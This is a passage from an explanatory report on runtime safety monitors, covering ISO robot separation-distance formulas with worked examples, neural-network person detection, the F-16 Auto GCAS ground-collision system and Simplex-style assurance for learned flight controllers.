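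*Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes the monitor as an external observer system, but real cells don't always keep it so separate from the robot. In *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used laser scanners to measure people's positions and speeds. But their system calculated the safe distance from the position and speed that the robot reported, and it sent its stop command to the robot's controller. A wrong report could have made the distance too short, and a frozen controller might not have carried out the command.

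*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes a system with even less separation between the robot's normal control and its protection. The robot's control system represents the person as an obstacle and adjusts the speed itself, so one fault there could disable both.

The standards also limit how often the safety parts may fail. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, generally required "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. The 2025 edition has a binding table of minimum levels for individual safety functions, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). It also requires protection against unauthorized changes to the safety settings, and checksums, which are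 numbers calculated from the settings to reveal whether anyone has altered them. These measures address the constraint route from the first section, where the sensor works but somebody has changed the rule. They would not reveal that the original setting was wrong.

### The protective distance, term by term

ISO first published the distance rule for robots in 2016, in a supplementary document, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved the formulas into a binding annex. That edition also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application. For example, an arm that can safely work beside people while holding a sponge may not be safe when holding a knife.

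The protective distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. Like the following distance in RSS, it adds up how far everything can move before the machine stops:

> *S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time *T*ᵣ runs from when the person enters the zone until the robot starts to brake, and *T*ₛ is the time it then takes to stop. *B* is the distance the robot covers while braking. The intrusion allowance *C* is how far part of a body can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and *Z* combines the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

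If nobody measures *v*ₕ, its standard value is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives the same value for people more than half a metre away and 2.0 metres per second for people closer.

Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop:

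| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's braking distance | measured | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance | from the sensor | 0.20 |
| Measurement uncertainty | from the sensor and robot | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.19 |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, because the person and the robot both keep moving during that time.

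The intrusion allowance depends on the smallest object that the sensor can detect. Bricher and Müller quote a rule for laser systems in which the allowance is 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the size of that object in millimetres. The 0.2 metres in the example is therefore the allowance for a sensor that can detect objects as small as 39 millimetres. However, in Tech Briefs' *Sound Off How Do Collaborative Robots Spot Human Operators*, NIST engineer Joe Falco describes a cell whose scanners detected people's ankles. A worker can lean forward with an outstretched arm while both feet stay outside the zone. If the designers allow 0.85 metres for that reach instead of 0.2, the total rises to 1.84 metres.

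Published distances can be much shorter. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a UR10e arm moving at 5 metres per second. The calculation leaves out the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty about the person's position, and it assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a braking distance of 5 centimetres. These figures are configurable safety limits, and the arm probably couldn't meet all of them at full speed. Stopping within 5 centimetres would require an average deceleration of 250 m/s², about 25 times the acceleration of gravity. The formula gives a safe distance only if the speed, stopping time and braking distance all come from the same movement.

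### From a distance to a speed limit

A simple robot cell has fixed zones. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows when they enter the yellow zone and stops when they enter the red one.

A more flexible cell calculates the highest safe speed from the current distance. If the robot brakes with a constant deceleration *a*, its stopping time is *v*ᵣ/*a* and its braking distance is *v*ᵣ²/(2*a*). Putting these into the formula and solving for the robot's speed gives

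> *v*ᵣ = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*ᵣ)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C* − *Z*)) − *aT*ᵣ − *v*ₕ

where *S* is now the measured distance. The robot in the example stops from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds, so *a* is about 3.3 m/s²:

| Distance to the person | Highest robot speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0 |
| 0.6 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.78 m/s |
| 1.19 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.33 m/s |

The first row uses the higher walking speed for people within half a metre.

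*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the planner a speed limit of this kind, so it can choose a route farther from the person, where the arm may move faster. This does not weaken the protection as long as the separate safety controller still enforces the limit. If the planner misjudges the person's position, the safety controller slows the robot down and the robot loses time.

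### Why the monitor needs no forecast

The distance rule is a grounded physical constraint because it uses a measured distance and a previously tested stopping performance. It does not predict what a person will do, so it treats a worker walking past the arm as if they were heading straight for it. A learned forecast might correctly predict that most workers will walk past, and would let the robot keep working. But when the forecast was wrong, the robot would still be moving fast as the person reached it.

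However, the worst case is a convention, and people can move faster than it assumes. Someone running at 3 metres per second would travel 1.2 metres during the robot's reaction and stopping time, so the required distance would be 1.75 metres instead of 1.19. The allowances for intrusion and uncertainty might cover part of the difference, but they are meant for other errors.

Stopping performance needs testing because it varies with speed, load and how far the arm reaches. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires manufacturers to supply stopping data at 33, 66 and 100% of the maximum for each, unless the robot has a built-in safety function that limits its stopping time or distance.

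A test result can also become outdated. If worn brakes increased the stopping time in the example from 0.3 to 0.45 seconds, and the braking distance in proportion, the robot would need 1.51 metres. A monitor that still used the old figures would approve distances up to 32 centimetres too short. The robot whose world model learned its braking distances on a dry floor has a similar problem, but here engineers can measure the stopping distance again and correct one number.

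The same applies to the robot's reported speed. If the arm in the example moved at 2 metres per second but its speed was reported as 1, the monitor would require a distance of 1.19 metres instead of the 2.22 metres needed. A designer can avoid the problem by sizing a fixed zone for the robot's maximum speed and reach, which takes up more floor space. Otherwise, the monitor needs a separate, safety-rated measurement of the arm's speed.

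StandICT.eu's *Test 3D safety sensors speed and separation monitoring cobot applications* describes a test of the complete system, in which a high-speed camera checks whether the monitor keeps the robot and the person far enough apart. Because the camera is not part of the monitor, it can reveal a delay or position error in the monitor's measurements.

### The time lost to slowing down

A cautious monitor slows production. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* notes that most improvements in operator safety have reduced efficiency, which makes companies less willing to use such robots. An ordinary scanner reduces efficiency further because it can't distinguish a worker from a passing cart.

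Bricher and Müller measured the cost in a real assembly task. A robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block and then elsewhere in the cell. They compared three ways to keep the person safe:

- Without any sensor, the arm always moved slowly enough that a collision would stay within the limits for force and pressure on the human body.
- With a conventional laser scanner, it moved at up to 1.6 metres per second and slowed down when the scanner detected somebody.
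- With a colour and depth camera, a neural network located the person, and the arm slowed down when the person came too close.

The researchers tested four networks in ten runs each. The best one cut task time by about 35% compared with the arm that always moved slowly, and by about 15% compared with the arm that used the scanner. If the slow arm took 100 seconds, the arm would take about 65 with the network and about 76 with the scanner. The conventional scanner, which uses no learned model, therefore achieved roughly two-thirds of the saving.

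Bricher and Müller attribute the remaining gain to the large intrusion allowance that a laser scanner needs. The network could locate individual body parts, so the robot didn't need to slow down as early. The experiment involved one person and one task, with no formal statistical tests. The time savings might be quite different in a cell where people pass all day, or one they rarely enter.

Some robots are instead allowed to touch people, within force and pressure limits that the 2025 edition lists for 29 regions of the body. Hartmann and colleagues expect distance monitoring will often remain the better choice when a task needs higher speeds, because a robot that may touch people has to move slowly even when nobody is near. They also expect the new measurement and documentation requirements to raise engineering costs.

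### When a neural network measures the distance

Bricher and Müller's camera system brings back some of the dependence on learned models that the scanner avoided. The network's output must pass through a safety controller because the arm they used accepts speed changes only as safety-rated signals. This makes the arm much more likely to stay within the speed limit, but the limit itself may still be wrong. If the network misses a person, the safety controller will reliably transmit a signal that allows the arm to move at full speed.

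The networks missed people entirely in certain poses, and they had particular trouble with the outstretched arms of seated people far from the camera. When something hid part of a person during the assembly task, two of the methods slowed the robot unnecessarily, which is a safe error.

Position errors also become harder to bound. The best network located body parts to within 15 centimetres in depth at distances of up to 4 metres, but at 6 metres the depth errors could exceed half a metre. Bricher and Müller based their allowance on average errors plus standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, about one in six exceeds the average plus one standard deviation, so this allowance is a weaker guarantee than a worst-case bound.

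Each of their accuracy measurements had 1,000 samples. Even with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.3%, so the test could not show that the system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. They describe their system as a feasibility study that is not certified for use.

The camera system's networks were unreliable, but they did not share a world model with a planner. The arm followed a path planned in advance, so the networks were independent of the robot's choice of movement. In a robot that also plans from camera images, the planner and the monitor might both fail to detect the same crouching worker, especially if they used the same encoder.

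One way to limit the dependence is to let the network lower the speed limit but never raise it above the scanner's. If the network missed a person, the scanner's limit would still apply. But this would remove the 15% saving, which came from moving faster than the scanner would have allowed. The network might still make the cell safer, for example by detecting an arm that reaches over an ankle-level beam.

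A company that wants the extra speed has to trust the learned measurement where the two limits differ. It could rely on that measurement only in the outer part of the cell and have the scanner stop the arm if someone comes closer. The inner zone would need to be large enough for the arm to stop from full speed, since a person the network missed could reach the boundary while the arm was still moving fast. Because the scanner needs a large intrusion allowance, little space may be left for the network to control.

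### Hazards the scanner does not measure

A scanner protects people from a moving arm only where its beam can reach. A worker behind a stack of crates may be invisible to it until they step out. In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) added a check for such hidden areas to a system with several laser scanners. A robot that treats every hidden area as occupied is safer, but it slows down for many that are empty.

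Other hazards do not depend on the distance to a person. The scanner can't detect that a cup is about to spill, that a pan is hot or that a pile of boxes is unstable. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that closes without securing the cup it was meant to hold, a failure that even a perfect measurement of the distance to the nearest worker would not reveal. For spills and toppling blocks, the learned filters of Nakamura and colleagues may be more useful, although they depend on a world model.

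Stopping can also cause an accident. If the arm in the example carried a 30-centimetre-wide pan of oil and braked at 3.3 m/s² for long enough, the oil's surface would settle at an angle of about 19 degrees, rising about 5 centimetres at the front edge. A gripper that loses power may drop its load, so the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 already had requirements for keeping hold of a load when the energy supply fails.

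The part of the standard that deals with robot cells (ISO, 2025) excludes loads that could lead to dangerous situations, such as molten metal and acids. A company that handles such loads therefore can't rely on the standard alone, even if it calculates the protective distance correctly.

### Robots that fall when they stop

A robot that balances on two legs needs its motors to stay upright, so it may collapse if a safety controller cuts their power. If brakes lock its joints instead, it may topple like a pole. When a stiff pole 1.7 metres tall tips over from upright, its top hits the floor 1.7 metres from the base at about 7 metres per second. A person standing 1.19 metres away, the distance calculated for the arm, would be within reach of the fall.

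Keeping the motors on while the robot stands still doesn't fully solve the problem, because a balancing robot has to keep making small movements and may need to take a step if someone bumps into it. A better fallback might be to kneel or sit down before the power goes off. If that took two seconds, a person could walk 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot would have to begin stopping much earlier than the arm does.

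Kneeling also requires the leg motors, the balance sensors and the software that estimates the robot's lean. The monitor may detect the danger independently, but its fallback relies on parts that the robot uses for normal walking. If the fault is a wrong estimate of the lean, an order to kneel could make the robot fall on the person the monitor is meant to protect. The designers could add a second balance controller with its own sensors, but both controllers would still use the same legs.

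A wide wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids this problem, but the robot can't climb stairs. Another option is to keep people farther away than the robot can fall, which gives up much of the benefit of a robot that can work in spaces built for people.

ISO 10218 does not settle these questions for balancing robots. ISO's rules for robot cells do not cover places open to the public or the mobility of robots mounted on mobile platforms, which would seem to include walking on legs. Hartmann and colleagues add that the part of the standard for robot manufacturers excludes household robots and service robots meant to interact with the public. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

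Until such rules are in force, developers of walking robots have to justify their own choice of safe state. Aircraft designers have a similar problem because a plane can't stop in flight either, so its monitor has to carry out a recovery manoeuvre instead.

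## The F-16 system that takes control to avoid the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a safety filter for fighter aircraft. When a crash into the ground is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

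Pilots also fly working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or distracted. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory developed the system with NASA and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16. The programme manager, Amy Burns, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing its accident rate. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and many warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

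### From the terrain map to the pull-up

The system repeats the following steps throughout the flight:

1. GPS and inertial navigation supply the aircraft's position and velocity. The software finds that position on a digital map of ground heights, which the pilot loaded before take-off.
2. The software scans the map ahead of the aircraft and sorts the ground heights by distance. It keeps only the highest point at each distance, which gives a side view of the terrain.
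3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction covers a short delay, the roll to wings level, a five-g pull and a climb, and it allows for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.
4. If the predicted path touches the terrain profile, to which the software adds a safety buffer, the autopilot flies the recovery. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

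Keeping only the highest points simplifies the comparison and makes it more cautious, because a peak slightly to one side counts as if it were straight ahead.

In step 3, the system forecasts the recovery, not the pilot's intentions. It treats a pilot diving to fire at a ground target the same as an unconscious pilot in the same dive, so it doesn't need to determine whether the pilot is conscious.

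### How long the system can wait

A simplified calculation shows when the recovery has to begin. The numbers are an illustration and not the F-16's actual performance.

Suppose the aircraft flies at *v* = 200 metres per second in a dive of *φ* = 30 degrees. It descends at 200 × sin 30°, or 100 metres per second. If it takes *t* = 1 second to roll upright and start the pull, the aircraft loses 100 metres before its path begins to curve. Gravity cancels about one g of the five-g pull, which leaves roughly four g to bend the path upwards. At constant speed the path is then an arc with a radius of *v*²/(4*g*), about 1,020 metres, and the aircraft loses another 137 metres before it is level. The whole calculation is

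> height needed = *vt* sin *φ* + *v*²(1 − cos *φ*)/(4*g*)

At the same speed, other dives give very different results:

| Dive angle | Descent rate | Lost in the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Height needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 35 m/s | 35 m | 15 m | 50 m |
| 30° | 100 m/s | 100 m | 137 m | 237 m |
| 60° | 173 m/s | 173 m | 510 m | 683 m |

Auto GCAS measures its margin in time because a system that always pulled up at 300 metres would interrupt the shallow dive about seven seconds too early and fail to save the aircraft in the steep one. The available reaction time is how much longer the system could delay the recovery before the aircraft would just scrape the ground. In the 30-degree dive, it is half a second at a height of 287 metres.

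In 1995, researchers studied when the system could act without annoying the pilot or letting the aircraft crash. They asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and to pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Hobbs and colleagues report that the results led to a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free if it starts with less time than that available, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Burns said the team designed the system to activate with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds available. In the 30-degree dive, a pilot at the 1.5-second limit would pull up at 387 metres, while the system would wait until between 317 and 262 metres.

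Waiting this long leaves little room for error. If the aircraft in the example could pull only four g, it would lose 182 metres in the pull-up instead of 137. Unless the terrain buffer covered the extra 45 metres, they would use up almost half a second, which is more than the margin at the later end of the range.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016 that the F-22 programme kept the automatic recovery manoeuvres but triggered them at a preset altitude instead of using a terrain scan. The system therefore doesn't need a terrain map, but a preset altitude can't adjust to the terrain or the steepness of a dive.

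### Preventing collisions comes third

Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 NASA presentation, lists the design priorities in order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Hobbs and colleagues write that putting collision avoidance last in this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, and it would then prevent no collisions. Pilots would soon have turned off a filter like the one in the maze, which kept the ball from the walls largely by stopping it.

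Under the first priority, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when its angle of attack is already very high. Under the second priority, it must stay inactive during landings. Pilots can also choose a smaller terrain buffer for low-level flying or switch the system off.

Pilots can also end a recovery at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, the NASA project manager, as saying that overriding the autopilot for 0.3 seconds in earlier tests lost hundreds of feet of altitude. But in the system's first rescue, the pilot joined in and pulled seven g, and by Air & Space Forces Magazine's account he recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. The designers accepted somewhat less protection when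 a pilot is confused so that an alert pilot could stop a mistaken recovery.

### What it shares with the aircraft

Auto GCAS is independent of the pilot's judgement and works when the pilot is unconscious, but it depends on the aircraft's own systems. It takes its position from the aircraft's navigation and flies the recovery through the same flight controls as the pilot. According to Skoog's presentation, it needs no additional sensors, and on F-16s with digital flight controls it is purely a software update.

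In the 30-degree dive, a navigation error that overstated the aircraft's height by 50 metres would delay the recovery by half a second. Small errors like this are always present, so the test programme measured how much the navigation, the terrain data and the autopilot each contributed to the total error. The buffer has to cover their combined effect.

Larger failures need a different defence. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed inertial navigation system, which must not cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A set of hardware and software tests called System Wide Integrity Management looks for single failures that could have such an effect. Hobbs and colleagues explain that, in runtime monitors generally, software can check that each component keeps sending a regular "heartbeat" signal and that incoming values lie within a reasonable range.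 These checks would catch a dead computer or an altitude of 90,000 feet, but not an altitude that was wrong by 50 metres. To catch that error, the aircraft would need to compare the altitude with a separate measurement, such as one from a radar altimeter, which times echoes from the ground.

The terrain map has a similar limitation. A check can detect a damaged or missing file, but not a new mast that nobody has added to the map. Even if the system predicts the recovery path perfectly, that path could still pass through the mast.

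When the system detects a failure in something it depends on, it doesn't activate. An unnecessary pull-up based on bad data could cause a crash, so the designers chose to leave the pilot in control without protection. An accident then requires both a failed system and a pilot who doesn't recover in time. The factory scanner instead stops the arm when it detects a failure, because stopping is usually safe for an arm.

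Those two failures are probably independent when a pilot passes out in a turn, but they may not be when a broken instrument has confused the pilot. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* describes a Taiwanese F-16V that disappeared on a night flight in January 2026 after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. The aircraft had no Auto GCAS, which could have helped only if its own inputs had survived the same fault.

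### The record since 2014

*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) announced on 19 September 2014 that the Air Force would begin fielding the system that autumn. Air Force Reserve Command dates the first installations to 2013, but the other official accounts put the start in September 2014. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system. It reached the F-35 in 2019, about five years ahead of the Air Force's 2016 schedule.

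AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The total is the Air Force's assessment of its own system, and rescues are hard to count because nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Auto GCAS acts late, which makes the judgement easier, since a pilot who hasn't reacted with half a second left is unlikely to recover. In two cases the pilots woke up during the pull-up and helped, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that their actions alone would have come too late.

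AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Confirming that figure would require a count of the equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, not just the eleven that were saved. The F-35 estimates are also projections. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's service life.

The evidence on false activations comes mainly from tests. Air Combat Command reports 103 development flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups "without a single failure". Crews triggered most of these by deliberately flying at the ground, so the total is better evidence that the system activates when needed than that it avoids false activations. Crews also flew runs to look for nuisance activations. But the Air Force's published totals cover rescues and test pull-ups, not unnecessary activations in service.

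The crashes that the system did not prevent fall mostly outside its reach:

- Two F-16 pilots died in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had only begun to install it. One became disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico and the other lost his bearings while approaching a base to land. A pilot whom Auto GCAS had saved wrote that it might have prevented both crashes. For the second, that would have depended on whether the system treated the approach as a landing, because it stays inactive then.
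- In December 2025 an F-16 of the Thunderbirds display team lost its engine at low altitude over California, and the pilot ejected. Military Times' *‘Misaligned’ fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash* (2026) describes the investigation. Pulling up can't keep an aircraft flying for long without thrust.
- Collisions between aircraft caused 24% of F-16 operational losses by AFRL's count in 2016. Auto GCAS does not look for other aircraft.

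The Taiwanese loss belongs in the first group. Older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so fitting the system requires new wiring, structural work and a special computer, and reports from Taiwan suggest that its older aircraft won't all have it until 2028. Teichmann (2026) notes in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* that work to expand and upgrade the F-16 version was still under way in the United States in April 2026.

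### A complex controller, a simple one and a switch

Engineers call this kind of supervision runtime assurance. A monitor checks a controller that nobody has fully verified and overrides it when necessary. One common form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It combines a complex primary controller, a simple backup that engineers trust and a switch between them. In the F-16, the primary controller is the pilot and the backup is the roll and pull-up. ASTM International's standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, F3269, allows for several backup manoeuvres.

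The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover the aircraft. If it waited for a violation, it would always be too late. An aircraft in a steep dive may already be unable to avoid the ground, even though it hasn't hit anything yet, like the robot ten centimetres from a wall in the first section.

To state the condition exactly, write *x*(*t*) for the state the aircraft would reach after *t* seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The present state is recoverable if

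> *x*(*t*) is allowed at every moment from 0 to *T*, and *x*(*T*) is in the backup set

where *T* is the length of the forecast. The backup set contains states in which the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, such as circling at a safe height.

Like a latent safety filter, the monitor predicts the next state under the primary controller's command and checks it. The command goes through only if that state is recoverable. Otherwise, the backup takes over from the present state. If the present state is recoverable, an approved command leads to another recoverable state, and a refused command starts a backup that will succeed. An aircraft that starts out recoverable therefore stays recoverable, whatever the primary controller does. Engineers can replace the primary controller without repeating the proof, which is a large part of the method's appeal for neural networks.

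The proof holds for the model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer applies if the real aircraft deviates significantly from that model. They also warn that longer forecasts are more sensitive to noise. Auto GCAS therefore depends on a prediction, unlike a fixed zone around a factory robot.

But its prediction is easier to trust than the learned safety values of latent filters. It covers a few seconds of one manoeuvre that test crews have flown well over a thousand times, and the ground does not move. Because the manoeuvre is fixed, the monitor also can't select an action just because the model overestimates its outcome, as can happen with the Bellman equation.

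That advantage shrinks when a system has several manoeuvres. The Air Force's system for avoiding other aircraft has nine, because a pull-up could cause a mid-air collision as easily as prevent one. A common approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then use it. If the model is wrong that the last one will work, the system has waited too long, because the other eight are already impossible.

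Two monitors can also require conflicting manoeuvres. A low-flying aircraft might have to climb to avoid a hill and descend to avoid another aircraft. AFRL has worked on a combined system that searches for a manoeuvre that avoids both. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a modular alternative, which handles the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would. Engineers can verify each module separately, but a manoeuvre to avoid the ground might then take the aircraft into a forbidden area.

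### When a learned controller flies the aircraft

The Air Force has begun to test learned flight controllers on modified F-16s. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, developed a monitor called Guardrails for such aircraft. A Simplex switch hands over all at once, which can be abrupt. Guardrails mixes the two commands instead:

> command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

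Far from any limit, *λ* is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the aircraft approaches the edge of the recoverable states, *λ* rises towards 1. At 0.3, the backup contributes 30% of the command.

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in 14 scenarios over five flights of the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Guardrails kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and permitted area, even when the pilot tried to break them. A human was the primary controller, so the flights are evidence that the monitor can handle hostile commands, but not yet that it works with an AI agent in the air.

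Other flights have used AI agents. In April 2026 the X-62 carried an outside supplier's agent and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). Military Embedded Systems' *Sensor-driven AI air intercept demo deemed successful* (2026) reports Lockheed Martin's count of 27 AI-controlled interceptions of a live target over eight X-62 flights. In July an AI agent flew an F-16 in a second programme, VENOM, with a pilot aboard to monitor it, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). These announcements come from organisations that ran or supplied the tests, and none states how many times a monitor or pilot had to intervene.

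The proof behind runtime assurance applies whether a human or a learned controller is flying, but a learned controller may be less independent of the monitor. A human pilot in daylight can see a mast that is missing from the terrain map, or notice that the ground is closer than the altimeter indicates. A learned controller may take its position from the same navigation system as the monitor. If that system overestimated the aircraft's altitude by 50 metres, the controller could fly too low and the monitor would pull up too late. A learned controller might also fly near the limit far more often than a human pilot, who could die in a crash. In the VENOM flights, the pilot aboard can still look out of the window. An aircraft without a pilot would need another source of that evidence, such as a radar altimeter that sends its readings to the monitor without using the controller's navigation system.
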